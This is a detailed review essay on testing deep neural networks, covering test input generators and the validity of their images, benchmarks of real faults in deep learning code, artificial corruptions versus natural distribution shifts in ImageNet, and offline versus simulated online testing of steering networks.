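DeepFault ranked last on MNIST's handwritten digits but first on CIFAR-10, while AdvGAN ranked first on MNIST and last on ImageNet. Someone who chose a tool by its MNIST results would therefore have chosen badly for photographs. Each comparison changed the network as well as the dataset, so we cannot tell which caused the reversals.

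Sinvad's perfect detection rate on ImageNet is an artefact of counting invalid images as successes. Mzoughi and colleagues could not adapt Sinvad's autoencoder to large photographs, and some of the images it produced were plain black.

The failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per seed or per generated image. DeepHunter found a failure for 72 per cent of the CIFAR-10 seeds, but only 6 per cent of the images it generated caused one. The rate per seed is high partly because the tool makes many attempts on each seed.

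Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that tools that find more failures tend to make less natural images. This fits most of the photograph results but not MNIST, where AdvGAN had both the highest detection rate and the lowest LPIPS. LPIPS is a rough guide to naturalness because it measures distance from the seed. An ordinary 5 could score badly because it is in someone else's handwriting, while a 5 changed slightly into a 6 could score well.

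### Better generative models

Sinvad had trouble with ImageNet in both studies, but it used a different generative model in each, so either the model or the search could be the cause. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search algorithm on a variational autoencoder, a generative adversarial network (GAN) and a diffusion model. In a GAN, one network learns to make images that another cannot tell from real ones. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps, and in this study a text prompt guided it.

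Their search starts from a correctly classified seed and keeps 25 altered latent vectors at a time. It gives each resulting image $x$ the score

$$fitness(x) = \sigma_{expected}(x) - \max_{i \neq expected} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the network's confidence in class $i$. It then combines and alters the vectors with the lowest scores, for up to 250 rounds, and stops when a score falls below zero, because another class has then overtaken the expected one. This tends to yield images near the boundary between two classes, where a person may hesitate as well.

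Maryam and colleagues generated 100 seeds for each model and task and had 364 people assess the failures. On house numbers, with the larger of two step sizes, the diffusion model produced 95 failures. The assessors agreed that 22 were valid, and only 4 of those kept their label. The GAN produced 83 failures, of which 15 were valid and kept their label. Ranking the two models by reported failures would have put the diffusion model first, even though it did worse on validity and labels combined. No model produced more than 15 valid failures that kept their label from its 100 house number seeds at either step size.

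The diffusion model did better on photographs. On CIFAR-10 with the larger steps, 37 of its failures were valid and kept their label, compared with 5 for the GAN. (The paper's text gives this as 32 times as many, but the difference is 32 failures.) With the smaller steps, it produced 71 failures from pizzas, and 65 of them were valid and kept their label. With teddy bears, the same model and the same tested network produced 86 failures, but only 39 passed both checks. Riccio and Tonella's high figures for ImageNet may therefore be partly due to their using pizzas.

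Later tools restrict the search more tightly. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) describes HyNeA, which steers a diffusion model towards an image that the tested network gets wrong while penalising pixel differences from the starting image. People judged that 79 per cent of its ImageNet images kept their label, against 46 per cent for the tool of Maryam and colleagues and 29 per cent for Mimicry, which mixes the latent vectors of two classes. This evidence is thin because only 20 people gave usable answers, their agreement was no more than fair, and the 46 per cent is based on four images. Weissl and colleagues also ran HyNeA on driving scenes, where it made an object detector fail every time, but they asked people to rate only the ImageNet images.

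Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to improve Mimicry by pulling each latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi(w - \bar{w})$$

At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes, and smaller values give more typical images. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 images at $\psi = 1$ and 20 of 25 at $\psi = 0.6$, but the accepted images became more alike. Lowering $\psi$ to get more valid images may therefore remove some of the unusual ones that the test was meant to supply. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) limits the search differently, by moving each seed only towards chosen examples of other classes and using automatic measures to check how close the result stays to the seed.

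A validity figure can also mislead if it covers all the images a tool makes instead of only those that cause errors. *DILLEMA* (2025), which uses language models and a diffusion model to alter photographs, reports that people correctly classified 99.7 per cent of a random sample of its images. Among the images that the tested network misclassified, people considered only 82.7 per cent valid. Invalid images are rare overall but more common among the failures, because a network is likely to get them wrong. An earlier human assessment by Riccio and Tonella found that failure-causing images were more likely to be invalid when the tested network was good than when it was poor. A good network makes fewer errors on valid images, so an invalid image may be the easiest way to get a wrong answer from it, which is a particular concern when testing networks good enough to deploy.

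### Valid but unlikely

A generated image can be valid and keep its label but still be unlikely to occur in ordinary use. Human assessors judged at least 96 per cent of DLFuzz's images valid on every dataset, the best record of any tool, because it adds only slight noise to its seed images. Such noise is more typical of an attack than of ordinary use. DeepJanus produced house numbers as bare black-and-white outlines, which people could often read but a street camera would hardly ever record.

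Generative models make more natural images, but a search does not sample those images as often as they occur in use. It favors images that lower the network's confidence, so it may return a hundred versions of a rare form of the digit 5 and none of a common form. Estimating how often each kind of image occurs in use requires other data.

Some invalid images are likely to occur in use. Maryam and colleagues describe invalid images as ones that cannot occur in the real world, which is true of a patchwork of half-formed objects but not of every image that people cannot label. For example, a car's camera facing a low sun can return an almost white frame. A validity check would remove that frame from the test set because it has no correct label, but the car still has to act when its camera returns one.

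## Benchmarks of real faults and how real they are

The tools described so far take a trained network and search for inputs that it gets wrong. Software engineers also use the term "fault detection" to mean finding the mistake in the code, data or settings that produced a bad network. Suppose a student trains a network to read digits, and it reads only one in ten correctly. A debugging tool examines the training program and may report that the last layer has the wrong activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's weighted sum into its output.

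Researchers who build such tools need to test them on programs whose faults are already known, and they prefer mistakes that programmers really made. Ordinary software has established collections of such mistakes, such as Defects4J, which contains 835 faults from 17 Java projects. For deep networks, researchers collect mistakes from GitHub, where programmers publish code with its history of changes, and from Stack Overflow, where they ask about code that doesn't work. Most come from Stack Overflow, because people often put a network on GitHub only once it performs well.

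In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) checked how faithfully five of these collections reproduce their sources. They count something as a fault only if the network is inadequate for its task because of a human error in development or training.

### From 490 faults to 49

The five benchmarks list 490 faults. Jahangirova and colleagues excluded 185 of them at the start because the link to the source was dead or missing, the post contained no code, or the entry was only a "how do I" question. Seven entries in one benchmark, Defects4ML, contained no fault because the supposedly broken program was identical to the fixed one or differed only in variable names and print statements.

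Two of the researchers then independently compared each of the remaining 305 with its source. A fault had to meet four conditions:

1. The broken code matches the code in the original post or commit.
2. The fix matches the fix given there.
3. The training data are the data named there.
4. The training data are realistic, which excludes random numbers but allows known datasets, carefully collected data and data from a sound mathematical procedure.

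Only 47 faults, or 15.4 per cent, met all four.

| Benchmark | Made for | Faults listed | Eligible | Met all four | Tried | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | studying mistakes in TensorFlow programs | 151 | 21 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepLocalize | evaluating a tool that locates faults | 41 | 38 | 11 | 11 | 6 |
| DeepFD | evaluating a tool that diagnoses faults | 52 | 36 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
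| Defects4ML | general use | 100 | 68 | 29 | 29 | 12 |
| SFData | evaluating a repair tool | 146 | 142 | 1 | 44 | 29 |

Jahangirova and colleagues waived the two conditions on data for SFData, which raised the number tried from 47 to 90. They did so because SFData contains only tensor shape faults. A tensor is an array of numbers, and a program crashes if it tries to combine two arrays whose dimensions don't fit, whatever numbers they hold.

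They ran the broken and fixed versions of each program 20 times. If the symptom was a crash, the broken version had to crash every time and the fixed version never. If the symptom was poor performance, the fixed version's worst run had to be at least as good as the broken version's best, and the difference had to be statistically significant. They reproduced 49 of the 90 faults. Since 29 of those are shape faults from SFData, at most 21 of the original 490 met all four conditions and were reproduced.

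Some of the 41 others may still be real mistakes, because in 19 cases the program depended on old software that the team could not install or adapt. In Defects4ML, however, nine of the supposed fixes made no significant difference and two made the network worse.

The 15.4 per cent also understates the share of faults that somebody really made, because the fourth condition excludes some faithful copies. For example, one person on Stack Overflow wanted to build an MNIST classifier but posted code that trained it on 20,000 rows, each all ones or all zeros. DeepFD uses exactly the same data, and the fault fails the fourth condition because it is unrealistic. If only the broken code and the fix have to match the source, 127 of the 305 faults pass, or 41.6 per cent.

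### A digit reader with a typing mistake

Another rejected fault in DeepFD comes from a Stack Overflow user whose network read handwritten digits with 10 per cent accuracy, no better than guessing. The program rescaled the training labels instead of the pixel values of the test images, which the accepted answer identified as a likely typing mistake. Correcting that line raised the accuracy to 95 per cent.

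DeepFD's fixed version corrects the line, but it also changes the batch size (the number of images the network processes between weight updates) and the activation functions of the last two layers. Nobody on Stack Overflow had suggested these changes, and one is a poor choice. The original last layer used softmax, which turns the ten scores into probabilities that add up to one. The benchmark replaces it with a sigmoid, which programmers normally use for yes-or-no decisions.

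The additions matter because a debugging tool's diagnosis is judged against the benchmark's fix. A tool that flagged the activation functions could get credit, although the programmer's only mistake was in the rescaling. DeepFD also contains programs whose broken version uses 20 per cent less training data than the original post and whose fixed version restores it. Here a tool could get credit for detecting a shortage that the benchmark's makers had created.

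Researchers who reconstructed faults from posts often had to invent missing details, since many posts leave out part of the code or don't name the data. But researchers built four of the five benchmarks to evaluate their own tools or analyses, and Jahangirova and colleagues warn that they may unconsciously have filled the gaps in ways that suit their methods. DeepFD and DeepLocalize include 34 faults from the same sources, but the two teams reconstructed them differently.

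Jahangirova and colleagues classified the mistakes in the benchmarks using a taxonomy that Humbatova and colleagues published in 2020. It lists 92 types of fault, drawn from 1,059 Stack Overflow posts and GitHub issues and from interviews with 20 developers. The benchmarks include 51 of these types, and 16 of them occur only once. The 305 entries contain 547 separate mistakes, of which 76 are wrong activation functions, 69 are errors in preparing the data and 41 are missing layers. Many types in the taxonomy came up only in the interviews, so collecting more posts from the two websites would not fill all the gaps.

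Most of the networks are also small. Of the 90 entries that use a well-known public dataset, 52 use MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The evidence on debugging tools is therefore not much closer to practice than the evidence on test generators, which also relies heavily on digit classifiers.

### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing avoids the search for real mistakes by inserting a known mistake into a working program and checking whether the tests or the debugging tool detect it. DeepCrime does this for deep networks by changing the program before training, for example by replacing the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces) or altering the training data. Its 24 kinds of change come from a study of 793 real faults. The tester can make these changes in both large and small networks, and knows what is wrong with each network.

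DeepCrime makes one change at a time, whereas 38 per cent of the benchmark entries combine several mistakes. It works only with Keras, a common software library for building networks, and has no operators for shape faults. Jahangirova and colleagues judged that it could fully reproduce 62 of the 305 entries, or 61 of 142 without SFData and TFBugs2018, the two benchmarks it suits least. Some of the entries it can reproduce may have been shaped by the benchmark's makers rather than by a programmer's mistake.

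Kim and colleagues, whose work Jahangirova's team cites, tried automatic repair tools on planted faults and supposedly real ones, and found that the tools did better on the latter. The planted faults were in more complex networks with larger training sets, so results on the real-fault benchmark may overstate how well the tools work. Three members of Jahangirova's team developed DeepCrime, a mutation testing tool, which gives them an interest in the comparison, but they recommend mutation testing only as a complement to better collections of real faults.

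### Grouping errors by likely cause

When a trained network has no known mistake in its code, testers can count only its wrong answers, and many of those can share one cause.

In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan and colleagues group similar errors to estimate how many distinct causes they have. They collect every image the tested network gets wrong in the training and test sets. VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, converts each image into 512 numbers that describe features such as shapes and colours. They add two more numbers, one for the image's true class and one for the tested network's wrong answer.

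Images are thinly spread in a space of 514 dimensions, which makes groups hard to find. A program called UMAP therefore maps them to fewer dimensions in a way meant to keep similar images close together. A second program, HDBSCAN, treats each dense region of images as a cluster and labels isolated images as noise. Aghababaeyan and colleagues discard the noise and count each cluster as one fault.

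Both programs have settings that affect the number of clusters, so the team tried more than 500 combinations for each network. They chose among them using two standard scores of how compact and well separated the clusters were, and a visual check of the clusters' features. For one digit-reading network, 1,215 errors on test images and 8,055 on training images formed 85 clusters. That network was only 88 per cent accurate, which is poor for MNIST, and a better one might make different kinds of errors.

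They then asked which measures of a test suite go with the number of clusters it reaches. One measure was geometric diversity,

$$G(S) = \det(V_S V_S^{T})$$

where each row of $V_S$ holds the features of one image in the suite $S$. The determinant grows as the images become less alike. As an invented example with two features, images at (1, 0) and (0, 1) score 1, images at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.36, and two identical images score 0.

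For each of six combinations of network and dataset, the researchers drew 60 random test suites at each of five sizes, giving 30 comparisons for each measure. Geometric diversity had a significant positive correlation with the number of clusters a suite reached in all 30. Seven coverage measures together had such a correlation in 18 of 210 comparisons, and plain neuron coverage had one in 2 of 30. The correlations for diversity were still modest, ranging from 0.26 to 0.39 on MNIST, so a tester could not reliably predict from a suite's diversity how many clusters it would reach.

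Diversity also had a built-in advantage, because both the measure and the clusters use features from VGG-16. A suite spread widely over those features might reach more clusters of any kind. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this by clustering the whole test sets of two networks, including correct answers. Suites that reached more of these general clusters did not reach more error clusters, which is somewhat reassuring, but repeating the experiment with features from a different network would be a stronger check. In preliminary work not published in full, they found that neither diversity nor coverage correlated with the rate of wrong answers, so the case for diversity depends on accepting the clusters as faults.

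The best evidence for accepting the clusters as real faults comes from retraining. Researchers took the ten largest clusters of images that each of two CIFAR-10 networks had misclassified. They added 85 per cent of one cluster to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the remaining 15 per cent and on the other clusters. On average, the two retrained networks classified 67 and 69 per cent of the held-out images correctly, but only 28 and 30 per cent of the images in the other clusters.

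The difference suggests that images within a cluster have something in common that retraining can correct. But the improvement on the other clusters is hard to interpret, because retraining on the original data alone might also have corrected some of those errors by chance, and the team does not report trying this control. The experiment covers only the largest clusters, and it does not identify a cause. Images in a cluster look alike and tend to have the same true class and the same wrong answer, so retraining on some of them would probably help with the rest even if several weaknesses in the network caused the errors.

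Later work nevertheless measures success by the clusters. *CAFD* describes a tool that chooses which images from an unlabelled collection are worth paying someone to label. It uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with words, to assign ten concepts to each image. For each concept, it computes a concept failure ratio, the share of training images with that concept that the network misclassifies. If the network misclassified 60 of 400 training images that CLIP associates with snow, the ratio for snow would be 0.15. The tool combines these ratios with the network's uncertainty and the labels of similar training images.

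The score is the number of clusters that the chosen images reach, divided by the largest number they could have reached. When the tool chose 100 images from CIFAR-10's test set, it reached 75 clusters, and the best rival reached 68. That is about 10 per cent more clusters, but the paper reports a 22 per cent improvement because it divides the gain by the difference between the rival's score and the maximum. With 500 images from ImageNet, the tool reached about 405 clusters, compared with 380 for the best rival. It led at every budget on all three datasets. The study adopts the clustering method but does not retest whether each cluster has a single cause.

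### Failures without a coding mistake

A digit reader can have correct code and sensible settings and still misread a style of handwriting that was missing from its training images. A debugging tool would find nothing in the program to repair. The missing images would count as a fault under Jahangirova's definition if leaving them out were a human error. But no developer can collect every style, and calling the omission an error would make almost any wrong answer a human error too.

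The benchmark faults also tend to be noticeable before release. Their symptoms are crashes, slow training and low accuracy, which led programmers to ask for help. More than half of the reproduced faults stop the program with an error message, so they would have to be fixed before the program could be used in a car or clinic. A network that reaches users has usually run without crashing and scored well on held-out images, so success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a tool would find the faults that remain in such a network.

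Clustering comes closer to failures in the field because it groups similar errors, such as misread sevens with a short top bar, whether or not the code contains a mistake. But it needs enough such images, already collected and labelled, to form a dense region. On house numbers, Aghababaeyan and colleagues discarded 213 of 3,009 test errors as noise. They consider this acceptable because testers care most about faults that cause frequent errors. However, their method measures frequency in the dataset, and a kind of image that appears there once may be common in a particular clinic or on a certain road.

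Jahangirova and colleagues recommend studies that record mistakes as developers make them, which would add kinds of fault that are never posted on Stack Overflow. These records would still end at release, before people use the network on handwriting that nobody had collected.

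## Artificial corruptions against natural changes in ImageNet photographs

Researchers have built several new test sets for ImageNet to see how trained networks cope with newly collected images. By 2020 there were enough of these sets, and enough published networks, to compare the effects of artificial and natural changes directly. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) checked whether networks that withstand artificial changes to a photograph also withstand natural ones. Testers would like them to, because adding fog to labelled photographs by computer is much cheaper than photographing real fog and labelling the results.

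### Fifteen ways to spoil a photograph

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark that applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption to ImageNet test photographs, each at five levels of severity. Three add noise like that produced by low light or faulty bits. Four blur the picture, as an out-of-focus lens or a moving camera would. Four imitate snow, frost, fog and a change in brightness, and the last four alter the contrast, stretch small regions, lower the resolution or compress the file.

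Every network gets the same 75 versions of each photograph, so the benchmark measures corruption robustness, not adversarial robustness. The score for corruption $c$ is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{AlexNet}}$$

where $E_{s,c}^f$ is the share of photographs that network $f$ gets wrong at severity $s$. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, allows for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, averages 76.7 per cent of AlexNet's errors over the 15 kinds. On clean photographs it makes only 55 per cent as many.

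The benchmark's average gives all 15 kinds of corruption equal weight, however common each is in practice. Hendrycks and Dietterich still expected progress on the benchmark to indicate greater robustness in general, because the corruptions are numerous and diverse.

### New photographs and neighbouring frames

Taori and colleagues used seven natural shifts, meaning shifts in which nobody has modified the images. ImageNetV2 is a new set of photographs that researchers collected by closely following the original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes. Two sets of video frames, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, each supplied two tests. One scores single frames, and the other counts a frame as wrong if the network misclassifies it or any of up to 20 similar neighbouring frames. For the last shift, ImageNet-A, researchers downloaded labelled photographs and kept only those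 that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

People reviewed the labels in these sets, so there is much less doubt about them than about the labels of generated images. People also score about as well on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set, so bad labels are unlikely to explain a network's lower score on ImageNetV2.

The 204 networks included 78 standard ones, 86 whose developers had tried to make them robust, and 30 trained on much more data than the usual training set. These groups add up to 194, and the paper does not explain the difference. Counting all the corruptions and attacks, there were 213 test conditions.

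### Effective robustness

A network that does better on ordinary photographs usually does better on unusual ones too. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They define effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = acc_2(f) - \beta(acc_1(f))$$

where $acc_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set, $acc_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that a standard network with the same $acc_1$ would typically reach. To find $\beta$, they convert each accuracy $a$ to $\ln(a/(1-a))$, which stretches the scale near 100 per cent, fit a straight line through the standard networks, and convert back.

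In an example from Taori and colleagues, network A scores 80 per cent on the standard set and 75 on the shifted one, while network B scores 90 and 76. Suppose that standard networks with those ordinary accuracies usually reach 68 and 81 per cent on the shifted set (these two figures are invented). A then has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and B has 76 − 81 = −5. B is still the better network to use, because it scores one point higher on the shifted set. Effective robustness is meant to show whether a method adds anything beyond ordinary accuracy. To catch methods that raise effective robustness while making a network worse, Taori and colleagues also compute relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a developer applies the method to a given network.

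### Little gain on new photographs

For example, training ResNet-50 on artificially distorted photographs, with two methods called DeepAugment and AugMix, raised its average accuracy on corrupted images by about 17 points, from 41.6 to 58.3 per cent. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2, which consists of new photographs, rose by less than one point, from −0.77 to −0.08.

The table gives the correlation between effective robustness to artificial changes and to each natural shift, excluding the standard networks. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no agreement.

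| Natural shift | Average over corruptions | Average over adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst neighbour | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst neighbour | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Taori and colleagues conclude that artificial robustness is at most weakly predictive of natural robustness. That is fair for new photographs but too strong for video, where several correlations are substantial. The highest, 0.84, is less useful than it looks because networks trained against attacks changed their answers less between neighbouring frames but were less accurate to begin with. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, their accuracy on the worst neighbouring frame averaged 8.5 points lower than that of the same type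 of network without such training.

The low correlation for ImageNetV2 also needs some caution. Nearly all the networks lie within about two points of the line, so there was little variation for any test to predict. This narrow range could partly explain the low correlation, but it also means that no method had yet achieved much.

Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted robustness to natural changes better than the average across corruptions did. Resistance to changes in brightness had a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 when the test used the compressed files of ImageNet-C, but 0.34 without the compression. Training on brighter and darker images did not improve robustness to natural changes. A network trained on changes in colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. But between neighbouring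 video frames, the trained network lost 18 points, almost as many as the ordinary network's 19.

Training on far more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it did not help reliably. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points higher than expected, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored slightly lower than expected.

Accuracy followed a different pattern on ImageNet-A than on the other sets. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Photographs chosen because one network fails on them are not necessarily hard for a better one, so failures collected from a benchmark model may be a poor guide to how a different network will fail.

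### Blurred photographs and French shops

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) disputed an early version of these findings and collected four new datasets. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. One of the other two shows shopfronts from Google StreetView, and the other shows clothing.

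They then tested networks trained on distorted images. DeepAugment distorts photographs by passing them through a second network with damaged weights, and AugMix distorts them by combining simple edits at random. The table shows the percentage of images that ResNet-50 got wrong.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With DeepAugment | With AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | 7.9 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
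| Renditions of the same classes (ImageNet-R) | 63.9 | 57.8 | 58.9 |
| Artificial blur from ImageNet-C | 65 | 55 | 54 |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7 | 54.2 | 54.4 |
| Shopfronts in North America | 27.2 | 30.5 | 26.6 |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7 | 59.1 | 55.4 |

The artificial distortions clearly helped on renditions and real blur. Using both methods together cut the error rate on ImageNet-R to 53.2 per cent, while the error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at about 8 per cent. With both methods, the error rate fell by 7 percentage points on real blur, compared with 20 on artificial blur.

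The networks had trained on shopfront pictures only from the United States, Canada and Mexico, and their error rate roughly doubled on those from France. Neither method did much to prevent this, and DeepAugment made it slightly worse. On the clothing images, changes in size, viewpoint and zoom made every network less accurate, and no method helped more than its gain in ordinary accuracy would explain.

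Hendrycks and colleagues describe their results as "a resounding validation" of artificial benchmarks. Their data support a narrower claim, because they checked ImageNet-C directly against only one kind of real corruption, blur, and their own results on shopfront photographs are a counterexample. They also question ImageNetV2 as a test, citing an analysis that attributes much of the drop in accuracy to statistical bias in how researchers selected its photographs. Correcting for that bias reduces the drop from 11–14 per cent to 3.6 per cent.

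The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their own tests and found that DeepAugment with AugMix gave ResNet-50 an effective robustness of 10.2 points there, but none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The results differ because the datasets contain different kinds of natural change. Blur and painting alter texture and fine detail, as do the distortions used in training. A French shopfront differs in its architecture and design, which blurring does not imitate. Similarly, artificial fog may help a tester predict how well a car's network performs in real fog, but probably not how well it performs on an unfamiliar road layout. Researchers have since applied such corruptions to a car as it drives.

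### Accuracy that moves together

Ordinary accuracy might predict performance on new photographs better than artificial tests do. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. When they rescaled the two accuracies and plotted one against the other, the models often fell close to a straight line. The line's fit, measured by $R^2$ (1 is perfect), was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.990 for CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Old and new kinds of model lay on the same line, and training for longer or on more of the same data moved a model along it.

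This supports Taori and colleagues more than it contradicts them, since the line is the baseline $\beta$ in their definition. The support is not fully independent, because the papers share three authors. Even when the results fall on a straight line, every network can lose ten points of accuracy under the shift while the ranking stays the same. Finding the size of the loss requires testing a few networks on the new data.

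Miller and colleagues offer a simplified model of how such lines arise. Two classes form round clouds of points in a space with many dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also pushes them in a random direction. Then, approximately,

$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_2) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_1)$$

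where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy into a distance along a bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. If $\alpha/\gamma$ is 0.7, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy falls to about 82, and one with 99 falls to about 95.

The random push has little effect because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, it almost certainly runs nearly parallel to the boundary. The relation can break down if someone who knows the classifier chooses the direction, since a push straight across the boundary does far more damage. Gradient-guided attacks and test generators use directions chosen this way, which may help explain why resistance to attacks did not predict performance on ImageNetV2.

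The linear relation between accuracy on familiar and new data also fails on some data that nobody selected using a network's results. In Camelyon17, a collection of breast cancer tissue images, models look for tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on familiar slides scored between about 50 per cent, which is chance, and 95 per cent on the new ones. Medical models with equal test accuracy can therefore perform very differently at a new hospital. Miller and colleagues attribute the differences between the hospitals' slides largely to staining and imaging, but do not fully explain why the models' scores vary so much.

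Random noise on CIFAR-10 images is another exception, with an $R^2$ of only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same statistical pattern as the images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93, as their model predicts. For photographs from wildlife cameras, the result depended on how they divided the data and on whether the networks had first been trained on ImageNet.

The relation can also reverse, so that models that are more accurate on familiar data are less accurate after a shift. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when the training data are noisy and many features are irrelevant to the task.

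### Newer comparisons

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a more favourable result for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Their scores on artificial corruptions correlated very strongly with their scores on ACDC, a collection of real scenes in conditions such as night, snow and fog. The paper concludes that researchers need not photograph such conditions. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) presents the same analysis in nearly the same words, so it adds no independent confirmation.

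The correlation is between raw scores, and a generally better network should score higher on both tests even if the corruption test measures nothing beyond ordinary accuracy. ACDC's conditions are also among those the artificial corruptions imitate. The result therefore fits what Hendrycks and colleagues found for blur, but it gives no reason to expect a similar correlation for changes in place or layout.

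A single average over corruptions can also mislead. *CNS-Bench* (2025) applied seven levels of contrast change to ImageNet photographs and found that the networks' ranking depended on the level. It also reports that training ResNet-50 partly on synthetic images improved its accuracy on a real shifted dataset without significantly reducing its accuracy on ImageNet. This is further evidence that artificial data can help with some natural changes.

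The 2020 scores are dated because all of Taori's networks predate CLIP and the later vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text. Miller and colleagues tested two CLIP models on CIFAR-10 without further training and found them slightly above the line for ordinary networks. Two models on one small dataset are not enough to tell whether robustness to artificial corruptions is still only weakly related to robustness to natural changes in current systems, and the 2025 comparisons do not settle the question either.

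## Errors on single images against failures in simulated driving

Offline tools such as *DeepTest* score a steering network on recorded images, but in a moving car each steering angle also changes the next image the network receives. The harm from small errors in a moving car depends on their direction as well as their size.

### Half a degree and a tenth of a degree

In an invented example, a car travels at 30 km/h along a straight road and receives a new image every tenth of a second, or every 0.83 metres. Each output of the network changes the car's direction. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulator that works much like this, where a command to turn by some angle shifts the camera's view by that angle a moment later. The driver in the recording went straight, so the correct output for every recorded image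 is zero.

Network A is wrong by half a degree on every image, and its errors repeat in the order right, left, left, right. The first error moves the car 7 millimetres to the right and the second straightens it. The third brings it back to the centre and the fourth straightens it again, so the car is never more than 7 millimetres off centre.

Network B is wrong by only a tenth of a degree, but always to the right. After one second the car points 1 degree off course and is 8 centimetres from the centre. It is 30 centimetres off after two seconds and a metre off after 3.7 seconds. An offline test ranks B as the better driver because its average error is 0.1 degrees, compared with 0.5 for A.

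The example assumes that B makes the same error on every image. In a moving car, B's first error makes the lane appear turned slightly to the left in the second image. If B responds by steering left, the error never builds up, and the car may run a few centimetres off centre for many kilometres. If B learned only from recordings of people driving in the middle of the lane, which include few images from a car that has drifted, its errors may grow. An offline test can't distinguish these cases because it supplies the next recorded image regardless of the network's answer.

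In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained varied steering networks in CARLA, a driving simulator with small towns. The networks controlled only the steering, while an automated expert with full knowledge of the map set the speed. They compared each network's errors on recorded images with how well it drove to a destination. The correlation was weak, and two networks with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove.

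They found two ways to improve the offline test. One was to measure errors on images from side cameras, pointing 30 degrees left and right, which look more like the view from a car that has gone off course. The other was to change the error measure. One of their alternatives is

$$\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{i\in V}\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T}(a_{i+t}-\hat{a}_{i+t})\,v_{i+t}\right|$$

where $V$ is the set of recorded images, $a$ the expert's steering angle, $\hat{a}$ the network's, and $v$ the speed. Errors in opposite directions cancel inside the inner sum. Over any four successive images, A's errors add up to zero and B's to 0.4 degrees, so this measure ranks the two correctly. Codevilla and colleagues report that the measures they propose correlate with driving quality more than 60 per cent better than the usual mean squared error. But the sum still runs over recorded images, so it can't show how a network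 responds once it has left the recorded path.

### Ninety simulated drives

Ul Haq and colleagues compared the two kinds of test on three networks from a public competition, called Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda. The networks were trained on 33,808 frames of a person driving. On 5,614 further frames, their average errors were about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.0 degrees.

The team first checked whether simulated images were a fair substitute for real ones. They couldn't recreate the recorded drive in their simulator, PreScan, so they generated 100 random drives with the features visible in the recording, such as sunny weather, and searched the recording for stretches with similar steering. For 92 drives they found a stretch where the steering angles differed by no more than 2.5 degrees on average. They then measured each network's average error on the simulated drive and on the matching stretch. The two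 errors were within 2.5 degrees of each other for 96 per cent of pairs with Autumn and 97 per cent with Komanda, but only 66 per cent with Chauffeur.

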